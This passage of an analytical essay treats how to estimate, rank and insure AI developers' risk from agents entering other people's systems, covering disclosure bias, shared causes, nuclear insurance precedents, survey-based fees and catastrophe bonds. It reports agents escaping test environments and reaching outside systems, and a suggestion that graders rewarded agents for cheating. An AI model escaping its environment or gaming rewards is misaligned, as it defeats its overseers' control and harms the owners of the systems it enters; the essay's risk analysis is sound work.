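Even with an agreed rule, one year of data is a poor basis for ranking developers. If one developer has had three events and another has had one, there is a 19% chance that the second has the higher underlying rate. If the counts are one and zero, that chance is 25%.

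The prior also fits the year badly. It gives each developer a one-in-six chance of any events in a year, so if the four developers' records were independent, the chance of all four having at least one would be about 1 in 1,300. Either 0.2 was too low or the events had common causes.

Another explanation is that the analyst chose this type of event because it had been in the news, and an event picked from the year's headlines will always have happened. The events of 2027 would be a fairer test of the prior if the analyst defined the type of event before the year began.

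### From an entry to a catastrophe

Most people who want a developer rated are more worried about disasters than about stolen health statistics. Suppose a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 50 people, and that each entry has some probability of escalating into one. No entry has done so, and nobody has measured the probability, so an analyst might assume anything from 0.0001 to 0.01.

| Events in one year | Catastrophes a year if 1 entry in 10,000 escalates | If 1 in 1,000 escalates | If 1 in 100 escalates |
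|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |

For a developer with one event, the estimated rate of catastrophe is between 0.00003 and 0.003 a year, or between one in 30,000 years and one in 300. The incident data help to estimate how often agents enter other people's systems, but they have not narrowed this hundredfold range, which comes from uncertainty about what happens after agents enter. Having three events instead of none multiplies both ends of the range by four, so the upper end would still be a hundred times the lower even if the entry rate were known exactly.

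A long run of harmless entries would rule out the higher escalation probabilities. It would take about 300 entries without a catastrophe to rule out a probability of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 1 in 1,000. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if all 80 had been entries, each with a 1 in 100 chance of escalating, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 45%.

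The earlier survey of forecasters provides a rough check on the top of the range, 1 in 100. Splitting its worldwide rate equally gave each large developer 0.0044 major harm events a year from all causes. If 1 in 100 unauthorised entries escalated to major harm, a developer with one such entry would reach three quarters of that figure from unauthorised entries alone. This makes 1 in 100 look high, although the survey is only another set of opinions.

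Escalation probabilities affect the ranking only because they differ between entries. An agent has few ways to kill anyone through a portal that holds aggregate statistics, but several through the control system of a water works. A developer with three entries at 1 in 10,000 would have a tenth of the catastrophe rate of one with three entries at 1 in 1,000, and about a fifth of the rate of one with a single entry at 1 in 1,000.

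To rank developers by catastrophe risk, the analyst would therefore need to estimate how likely each incident was to become a catastrophe, as nuclear regulators do for precursors to reactor accidents. For that, developers would have to publish what each agent could have reached and which remaining defence stopped it.

### When evidence goes out of date in months

The calculation so far assumes that a developer's underlying rate stayed the same all year, but developers replace their models every few months and may change their safeguards even faster. OpenAI told Forlini that it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If the block works, the entries of May and June are a poor guide to next year's rate. California's complaint casts doubt on this by alleging that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment and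 reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors allegedly noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

If evidence loses half its relevance in six months, the discounting formula limits a developer's effective exposure to 0.72 years, however long its record. A clean record could then lower the mean only from 0.2 to 0.175, about 13%, so a developer that had been careful for a decade would get almost the same rating as one that had opened last month.

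The date of an event would also affect the ranking, because evidence would lose weight as it aged. One year's record would be worth 0.54 years of exposure. A developer with one event last week would have a mean of 0.36, compared with 0.27 if the event had happened six months ago. By mid-November this would favour Google, whose test took place in May. But the test became public only in September, so the evidence had lost more than a third of its weight before outsiders could use it.

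Such delays are normal. Brianna Monsanto, in *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, reports on a list of 59 public incidents kept by the AI security company Manifold Security. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, long enough for the evidence to lose 23% of its weight. A rating in mid-November would also miss many of the events since early September. Treating those weeks as free of incidents would make every developer look safer, especially those slowest to disclose.

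Rapid change also undermines the prior. If a developer's evidence can never be worth more than 0.72 years, a prior worth five developer-years would have to draw on at least seven developers with very similar rates. An analyst who accepts the six-month half-life should therefore use a weaker prior. With a prior worth one developer-year and the same mean of 0.2, a long clean record would lower the mean by 42%, and one event last week would raise it to 0.78. The rating would then vary a lot by chance, as it does with any weak prior.

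Developers could help by publishing the date of each entry, the model involved, and when they changed their safeguards. An analyst could then choose a half-life based on how often models and safeguards change, instead of guessing at six months. Reporting incidents promptly would help more than any formula, because with a six-month half-life a report that arrives a year late has a quarter of its original value.

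### When several events have one cause

The Google and Meta cases involved the same outside tester, the security startup Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told the Associated Press that Meta's case involved a test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. One fault may therefore have caused events at two or even three of the four developers.

An analyst could respond by leaving out the events for which the tester was to blame. Google and Meta would then drop from 0.33 to 0.17. If the same fault explains all three of Anthropic's incidents, Anthropic would drop from 0.67 to 0.17, and the three companies would tie. The ranking would then show only that OpenAI is worse than the rest.

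It is still better to keep the events, because the developers chose the tester and could have checked whether the test environment was connected to the internet. A forecast also has to cover bad luck with contractors, since the next one may make a similar mistake. Raters can record that the events share a cause, then lower all the affected ratings together once someone has confirmed that the fault is fixed.

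Shared causes also make developers more likely to have events in the same year. Suppose two developers each have a rate of 0.33 events a year. If their events are independent, there is an 8% chance that both will have one next year. If half of each developer's rate comes from faults at a shared tester that affect both, the chance is 17%. Neither developer's rating changes, so a ranking would not show the difference.

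OpenAI's incidents may also have a common cause. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's own investigation, the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October took place in May or June. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that the cause was automated graders rewarding agents for successful cheating in earlier training.

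If one fault in training caused all four of OpenAI's entries, counting them as one would lower the company's mean from 0.83 to 0.33, the same as Google's. But the fault would also be a reason to expect more entries until someone fixed it. A single count cannot represent both a low chance of developing such a fault and a high rate of entries while it lasts. Estimating the two separately would be better, but it takes more data than one year provides.

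OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that every major AI lab has found the same problem. If that is true, much of the risk comes from how the whole industry trains agents, and belongs in the generic rate instead of in any company's multiplier. The generic rate is unclear, though. The nine tests or tasks in the table come from four developers, which gives 2.25 per developer-year. If those nine had only two causes between them, one at Irregular and one in OpenAI's training, the rate would be 0.5. Both figures leave out developers that have reported no entries, which makes them too high, and neither allows for unreported entries.

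The most useful disclosures would be the cause of each entry, the name of any contractor involved, and whether other developers used the same test environment. Google and Meta would lose little by publishing this, because news reports have already named the tester.

### When some developers find and publish more

Developers differ in how hard they look for incidents and in how many they publish. Anthropic found its three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its own after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Outside researchers published the wiki incident. OpenAI said it had not disclosed it because it was similar to incidents it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

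METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how strongly disclosure affects incident counts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 21 incidents of misbehaviour by agents from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the two companies by this list would put Anthropic far behind OpenAI because Anthropic had published more. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

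By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public, about a third of the more than 80 it allegedly reported to the state. It had also notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. These figures count different things, and most of the incidents may not have been entries. OpenAI may also have published the serious incidents first, in which case the unpublished ones would matter less.

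The obvious correction is to multiply a developer's exposure by the share of its events that it finds and publishes. Suppose three fictional developers each have three entries in a year:

| Developer | Share found and published | Published events | Mean without correction | Mean with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | all | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Partly open | one third | 1 | 0.33 | 0.375 |
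| Closed | none | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The three developers are equally dangerous, yet the open one is still rated more than three times as bad as the closed one. The correction is sound, but it only stops a record that nobody could see from counting as evidence of safety. The closed developer's rating returns to the prior of 0.2 because the correction cannot reveal the missing events.

An analyst could give closed developers a higher prior, but would need evidence that they have more events to know how much higher to set it. Without that evidence, leaving them out of the ranking would be more honest than printing 0.20 beside 0.67. If they were ranked anyway, the best way for a developer to get a good place would be to stop looking for events.

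Testing can also cause incidents. The Google and Meta incidents happened during tests of what their models could do to other people's computers. A developer that skipped such tests would have avoided these incidents but might have released a more dangerous model. A low count of test accidents is therefore a good sign only if the developer runs many tests.

Publishing the number of runs reviewed would partly fix this. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs give a rate of one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. A developer with one recorded incident in 20,000 runs would rank better than Anthropic by yearly count but worse by rate per run. Runs also vary in length and in the agent's task, so anyone comparing companies would first need to sort them by type.

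Incident reports need more detail too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) asks for activity logs, documentation of the system and what it had access to, and information about the agent's tools. It recommends that developers keep these records and give them to investigators on request. Investigators also need to be free to choose which period they study. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident but, according to Fortune (2026), limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Most of the incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page happened earlier.

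In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that may give outside assessors wider access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Apollo will have access to records of flagged behaviour and OpenAI's response. Assessors with this access could measure the share of incidents that OpenAI catches. If they planted 50 harmless imitation break-ins and the monitors flagged 40, the share would be about 80%. If OpenAI then published a third of what it caught, outsiders would see about 27% of all incidents.

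Having that figure for only one of the four developers could make a ranking less fair. The assessors will probably find incidents that OpenAI had missed, which would raise its count but not those of the other three. A fair comparison requires the same kind of test at all four companies.

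## Using the figure to set premiums, fees or permissions

The chemical operator's analyst ended with a mean of 0.0051 serious failures per site-year. If each evacuation costs $20 million in damages, an insurer covering all five sites would expect to pay 0.0051 × 5 × $20 million, or $510,000 a year, and would have to charge at least that much. If it based the premium on the median rate of 0.0031 instead, it could expect to lose money. With 100 similar operators, it would collect $310,000 a year from each and pay out an average of $510,000 for each.

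Making payments depend on the estimate gives the operator a reason to influence it. The operator may repair its valves, as intended, but it may also dispute what counts as an evacuation, leave leaks out of its records or look for a lenient auditor. An estimate that was fairly accurate when used only for research can therefore become less accurate when money or permission depends on it.

### Nuclear premiums and nuclear fees

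American reactor owners have paid one charge that depends on how each plant is run and another that does not. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, they must insure against harm to the public. A pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the cover and inspects the plants, partly to gather information for rating each risk (American Nuclear Insurers, *Engineering for Safety*). The pool uses the inspections to set an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that this factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assessments and with the nuclear industry's own safety index.

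This is an organisational multiplier with financial consequences. The correlation is weak evidence that it works, because the pool's inspectors keep in touch with both of the other organisations to avoid duplicating work, and the three may share information.

The general level of premiums can be compared with the accident record. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, for $500 million of cover. If every accident used up the whole cover and insurers had no other costs, they would break even at one accident per site about every 450 years. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The Rasmussen study had estimated once in 20,000, and a 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

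On the longer record, the insurers' figure of one in 400 looks about ten times too high, and Rasmussen's about five times too low. At the insurers' rate, American reactors should have had about 11 core melts in their roughly 4,300 reactor-years, but they have had one. A premium isn't a pure estimate of risk, though, because it also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for caution.

The government promised to pay claims above the private cover, and in return charged each plant a much cruder fee, equal to its maximum power multiplied by a fixed number. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that such a fee could influence only the size of the reactor an owner built. Two reactors of equal power paid the same fee even if one was twice as likely to have an accident.

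Today reactor owners share the cost of large accidents instead. If an accident costs more than $500 million, every owner can be charged up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This gives owners a reason to care about safety at each other's plants, but they pay the same share per reactor however well they run their own.

Insurers of the reactors themselves had to decide how much weight to give a short record. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, a rating guide from about 1972, weights the record by P ÷ (P + K), where P is the premium earned over 20 years and K is $500 million. This is the same form as the weight T ÷ (b + T) in the gamma-Poisson update, with premium in place of site-years. With $100 million of premium, the record gets a weight of 17%. The committee chose K so that the weight would not reach 50% until about 1982.

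### A fee per training run, set by survey

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a government indemnity for AI developers that would price risk better than the nuclear fees did. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of effective compute (the number of calculations, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers' own, would supply the probabilities. A developer that skipped the most recent survey could not train a new frontier model.

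Nobody can wait for the disasters to find out which experts were right, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the score is

information score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks how likely a model of a certain size is to cause a particular disaster within five years:

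| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 20% | 40% | −0.69 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 50% | 45% | 0.11 |
| Above 1% | 30% | 15% | 0.69 |

The answer "above 1%" earns the most because it is twice as common as people predicted, even though it is not the most common answer. A second part of the score rewards people for accurately predicting how common each answer will be.

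The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% will usually expect that belief to be more common than someone who doesn't hold it would. She therefore expects her true opinion to be more common than the average prediction, so giving it maximises her expected payment. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying as long as enough of the others are honest. But the rule doesn't reward accuracy, so if all the experts have learned the same mistake, they still maximise their expected payment by reporting it.

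Developers also have an incentive to understate their risk, because a low estimate means a low fee. Suppose the fee is the average estimate from 100 respondents times $10 billion of damage. If everyone answers 1%, the fee is $100 million. A developer that answers zero instead lowers its fee by $1 million, so lying is profitable unless the developer loses more than that in survey payments. Trout suggests either making the payments much larger or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee.

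Ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee removes its incentive to answer too low, but it can still gain by answering too high to raise its rivals' fees. A developer that answered 10% would add about $9 million to each rival's fee. Trout considers this rivalry useful because it makes it hard for developers to agree on low answers. Trout would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. The main protection against dishonest answers is that most respondents would be independent experts. Using the median answer instead of the average would also help, since one extreme answer hardly changes the median.

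A bigger problem is that a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same fee for equally large training runs, which is the fault Trout finds in the nuclear fees. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, and the sample survey question is about a model trained with a given amount of it, not about a named developer. Better safety would lower a developer's fee only if it persuaded experts that such models in general had become safer. The survey could cover each developer separately, but independent experts know much less about individual developers.

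The fees would help pay for safety research. Trout would match developers' contributions with a formula that favours projects with many backers. Under the usual version of this formula, a project given $1 million by each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while a project given $4 million by one developer would get no matching money. Trout acknowledges that both this formula and the truth serum need more testing.

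### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes getting the price from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds like those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company that holds it in safe assets. The AI developer would pay them a yearly coupon, and if a defined disaster happened, some or all of their money would go towards the damages. A Catastrophic Risk Index, based on independent audits, would set a surcharge for each developer.

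The coupon has two parts, the expected loss and a reward for bearing the risk:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, so the developer pays 10 to 14% of the cover a year. If five developers each pay $10 million, their $50 million buys roughly $350–500 million of cover.

The 2% is an assumption with no loss record behind it. The price is proportional to the expected loss, so a tenfold error in one is a tenfold error in the other:

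| Expected loss per year | Developer pays per year | Cover that $50 million a year would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 to 1.4% | $3.6–5 billion |
| 2% | 10 to 14% | $360–500 million |
| 20% | 100 to 140% | $36–50 million |

In the last row the developer would pay at least as much each year as it could ever get back, so no bond would be sold. The risk multiple gives investors some protection against error in the estimate. At a coupon of 10 to 14%, they break even if the true expected loss is five to seven times the assumed 2%, but lose money if it is ten times.

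This uncertainty would make differences in management hard to detect from the coupon. The studies of safety culture supported a multiplier of about 1.35 for an organisation one standard deviation worse than average, which would raise its coupon by 35%. An increase in the risk multiple from 4 to 6 would raise the coupon by 40%. A developer could therefore improve its audit score considerably and still have its coupon rise because investors had become more nervous.

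The bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quick, but it is hard to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe. Using total AI losses across the industry as the trigger would avoid arguments over blame, but a careful developer's bond would then pay out for a careless one's accident. AI Frontiers suggests that a measurable event move the money into escrow and a court later release it.

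In a variant from 2026 called the AI risk bond, each developer writes its own trigger, and investors charge more if it is vague or too easily met. Regulators then don't have to list every possible failure. However, a developer could get a low price by choosing as its trigger a disaster that almost never happens, so two developers' bond prices would be comparable only if their triggers were the same.

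### What insurers were selling in late 2026

The price of ordinary insurance for AI developers might also show what insiders think of the risk, but there is little such insurance to examine. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That is a tenth of the liability cover at one nuclear site. The head of Testudo, a company that insures AI risks, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but could not find it.

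Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the filing for its stock market listing. National Law Review quotes it as saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company added that it might be unable to get some AI cover. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, but the insurers' low limits are some evidence for this warning.

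Insurers are deciding what to do about "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risk is of this kind, so nobody has set a price for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called such exclusions a backward step and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that some insurers advertised cover for model errors while others excluded AI altogether. The comparison used public statements, though, and a policy may cover less than its advertising suggests.

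Leung and colleagues think the only really new difficulty is that many businesses depend on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. The report, whose many co-authors include insurers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that insurers could provide cover in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and use model test results to set prices. For the most extreme risks, it suggests catastrophe bonds, government support or an insurer that the developers own together.

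Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers priced the total risk fairly well, though exclusions and limits also protected them. The ratio is little evidence of whether they charged riskier customers more. Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will manage to do so with AI developers, and expect premiums to depend mostly on a company's size and the sectors it serves.

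Trout replies that even crude prices can discourage a developer from deploying too much too fast. Insurers can also refuse to cover customers who lack particular safeguards, as some cyber insurers do with customers who log in using only a password. They can set such a condition without knowing how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

### Raising the score instead of the safety

The chemical operator could halve its API multiplier without improving its maintenance, which is rated 20. Its overall audit score is 35. If it raised its ratings for training, written procedures and drills by 25 points each, the score would rise to 50 and the multiplier would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. An insurer that charged in proportion would cut the $510,000 premium by $255,000, which is probably more than new manuals and a few well-rehearsed drills would cost.

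Even an honest improvement would earn too large a discount. If the correlation studies are right, sites that score 50 have about 26% fewer failures than sites that score 35, which is worth about $130,000 a year. A discount of that size would be fairer and would give the operator less reason to game the audit, but also less reason to pay for real repairs.

An auditor can make gaming harder by testing valves without warning, changing some of the questions each year and giving more weight to things that are hard to fake. For an AI developer, this would mean keeping some test tasks secret and checking that the model being tested is the one customers use. Once a score affects the price, companies change what they do to raise their score. Earlier evidence that the score predicts failures is then less reliable, so someone has to keep comparing scores with incidents.

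A liability insurer can also save money by helping its customer lose fewer lawsuits, even if the customer causes just as much harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers help clients reduce liability by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves negligence, because it leaves lawyers less to argue about and makes preventing harm the better investment.

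### Penalties for candour and raters paid by the rated

With the illustrative prior used for AI developers' incidents, a developer that discloses one unauthorised entry in a year doubles its estimated rate, from 0.17 to 0.33. If its premium were $10 million a year and proportional to that rate, the disclosure would cost it another $10 million a year. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could help to enforce the industry's voluntary safety accord. He said an insurer might deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That threat would frighten directors into fixing problems, but it would also give them a reason to want problems left unrecorded.

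Developers have a financial incentive to report an incident only if hiding it costs more on average than reporting it. If reporting costs $10 million and outsiders discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for hiding must be more than $50 million. A regulator could also make reporting cheaper, for example by ignoring the first report of a new kind of fault if the developer fixes it promptly.

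Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity encourages reports, which would improve the generic rate but not any one developer's multiplier, because nobody would know whose incidents they were.

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor also gives the auditor a reason to score it generously, since low scores may lose the auditor the work. Banks that calculated their own capital requirements had an even more direct conflict of interest. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on all developers, forbid them from selling advice to the companies they audit, and have a second team repeat a random sample of audits.

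An insurer is also paid by the company it rates, but it loses money if the rating is too generous. This is the best argument for letting insurers do the rating. The argument is weak for catastrophes, because an insurer with a $50 million limit would bear only 0.5% of a $10 billion loss and has little reason to study losses above its limit. Competition can also lead insurers to charge too little. Trout's preferred remedy is a single insurer owned by the developers, each of which would help to pay for the others' disasters and so would want them rated strictly. But the developers would then own the company that rates them, and they would all gain if it underestimated the risk of the whole industry.

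### Probabilities, intervals, tiers and rankings

Permissions are harder to set than premiums because a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision. Suppose a regulator allows at most 0.005 serious failures per site-year. The operator's mean was 0.0051 with a lognormal prior and 0.0041 with a gamma prior, so the choice of prior would determine whether it passed, even though its sites and records are the same. An applicant with a good statistician could therefore choose a prior that gives a passing estimate.

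The regulator could use the 90% range of 0.0005 to 0.016 instead. It would grant permission if the whole range were below the limit, refuse if the whole range were above it, and otherwise impose conditions, such as smaller tanks or a one-year licence. The operator then has a reason to reduce the uncertainty. Its record of four leaks lowers the top of the range to 0.012. A record of eight leaks would raise it to 0.018, and an operator with that record would rather not hand it over, so the regulator would have to treat missing records as evidence of higher risk.

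Sometimes a decision doesn't need a precise probability. Suppose delaying an AI model for a year costs $2 billion and prevents a possible disaster costing $50 billion. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 4%. The illustrative range for a developer with one unauthorised entry was 0.003% to 0.3% a year. All of that range is below 4%, so delay would not be worthwhile despite the hundredfold uncertainty. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.2%, which is inside the range, so the decision would need a more precise estimate.

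Other rules don't use probabilities. Minimax regret, for example, picks the option whose worst possible mistake would cost the least. Wrongly releasing the model in the $50 billion case costs $48 billion more than delaying it, and wrongly delaying it costs $2 billion, so the rule favours delay. The rule suits people who have no idea how likely the disaster is. But it would give the same answer if the chance were one in a trillion, so a regulator who always followed it would forbid almost anything with a terrible worst case.

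Placing companies in broad tiers implies less precision than giving each one a probability. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true failure rates, an organisation from the best-scoring third is safer than one from the worst-scoring third about 68% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 86%. Organisations near a boundary can easily be put in the wrong tier. If the lowest tier ended at a score of 40, the operator would fall into it by 5 points, but two audit teams can easily differ by 10. The regulator can reduce this problem by keeping the price difference between neighbouring tiers small, or by auditing borderline cases twice.

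A full ranking needs no generic rate, but it makes finer distinctions than the evidence supports. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with actual safety, the better-scoring of two randomly chosen organisations is safer only 60% of the time. A ranking also can't show whether the best developer is safe enough to be allowed to continue, or whether the worst is dangerous enough to be stopped. It is more useful to a regulator with too few inspectors, who has to choose which organisation to visit first and loses little by choosing wrongly.
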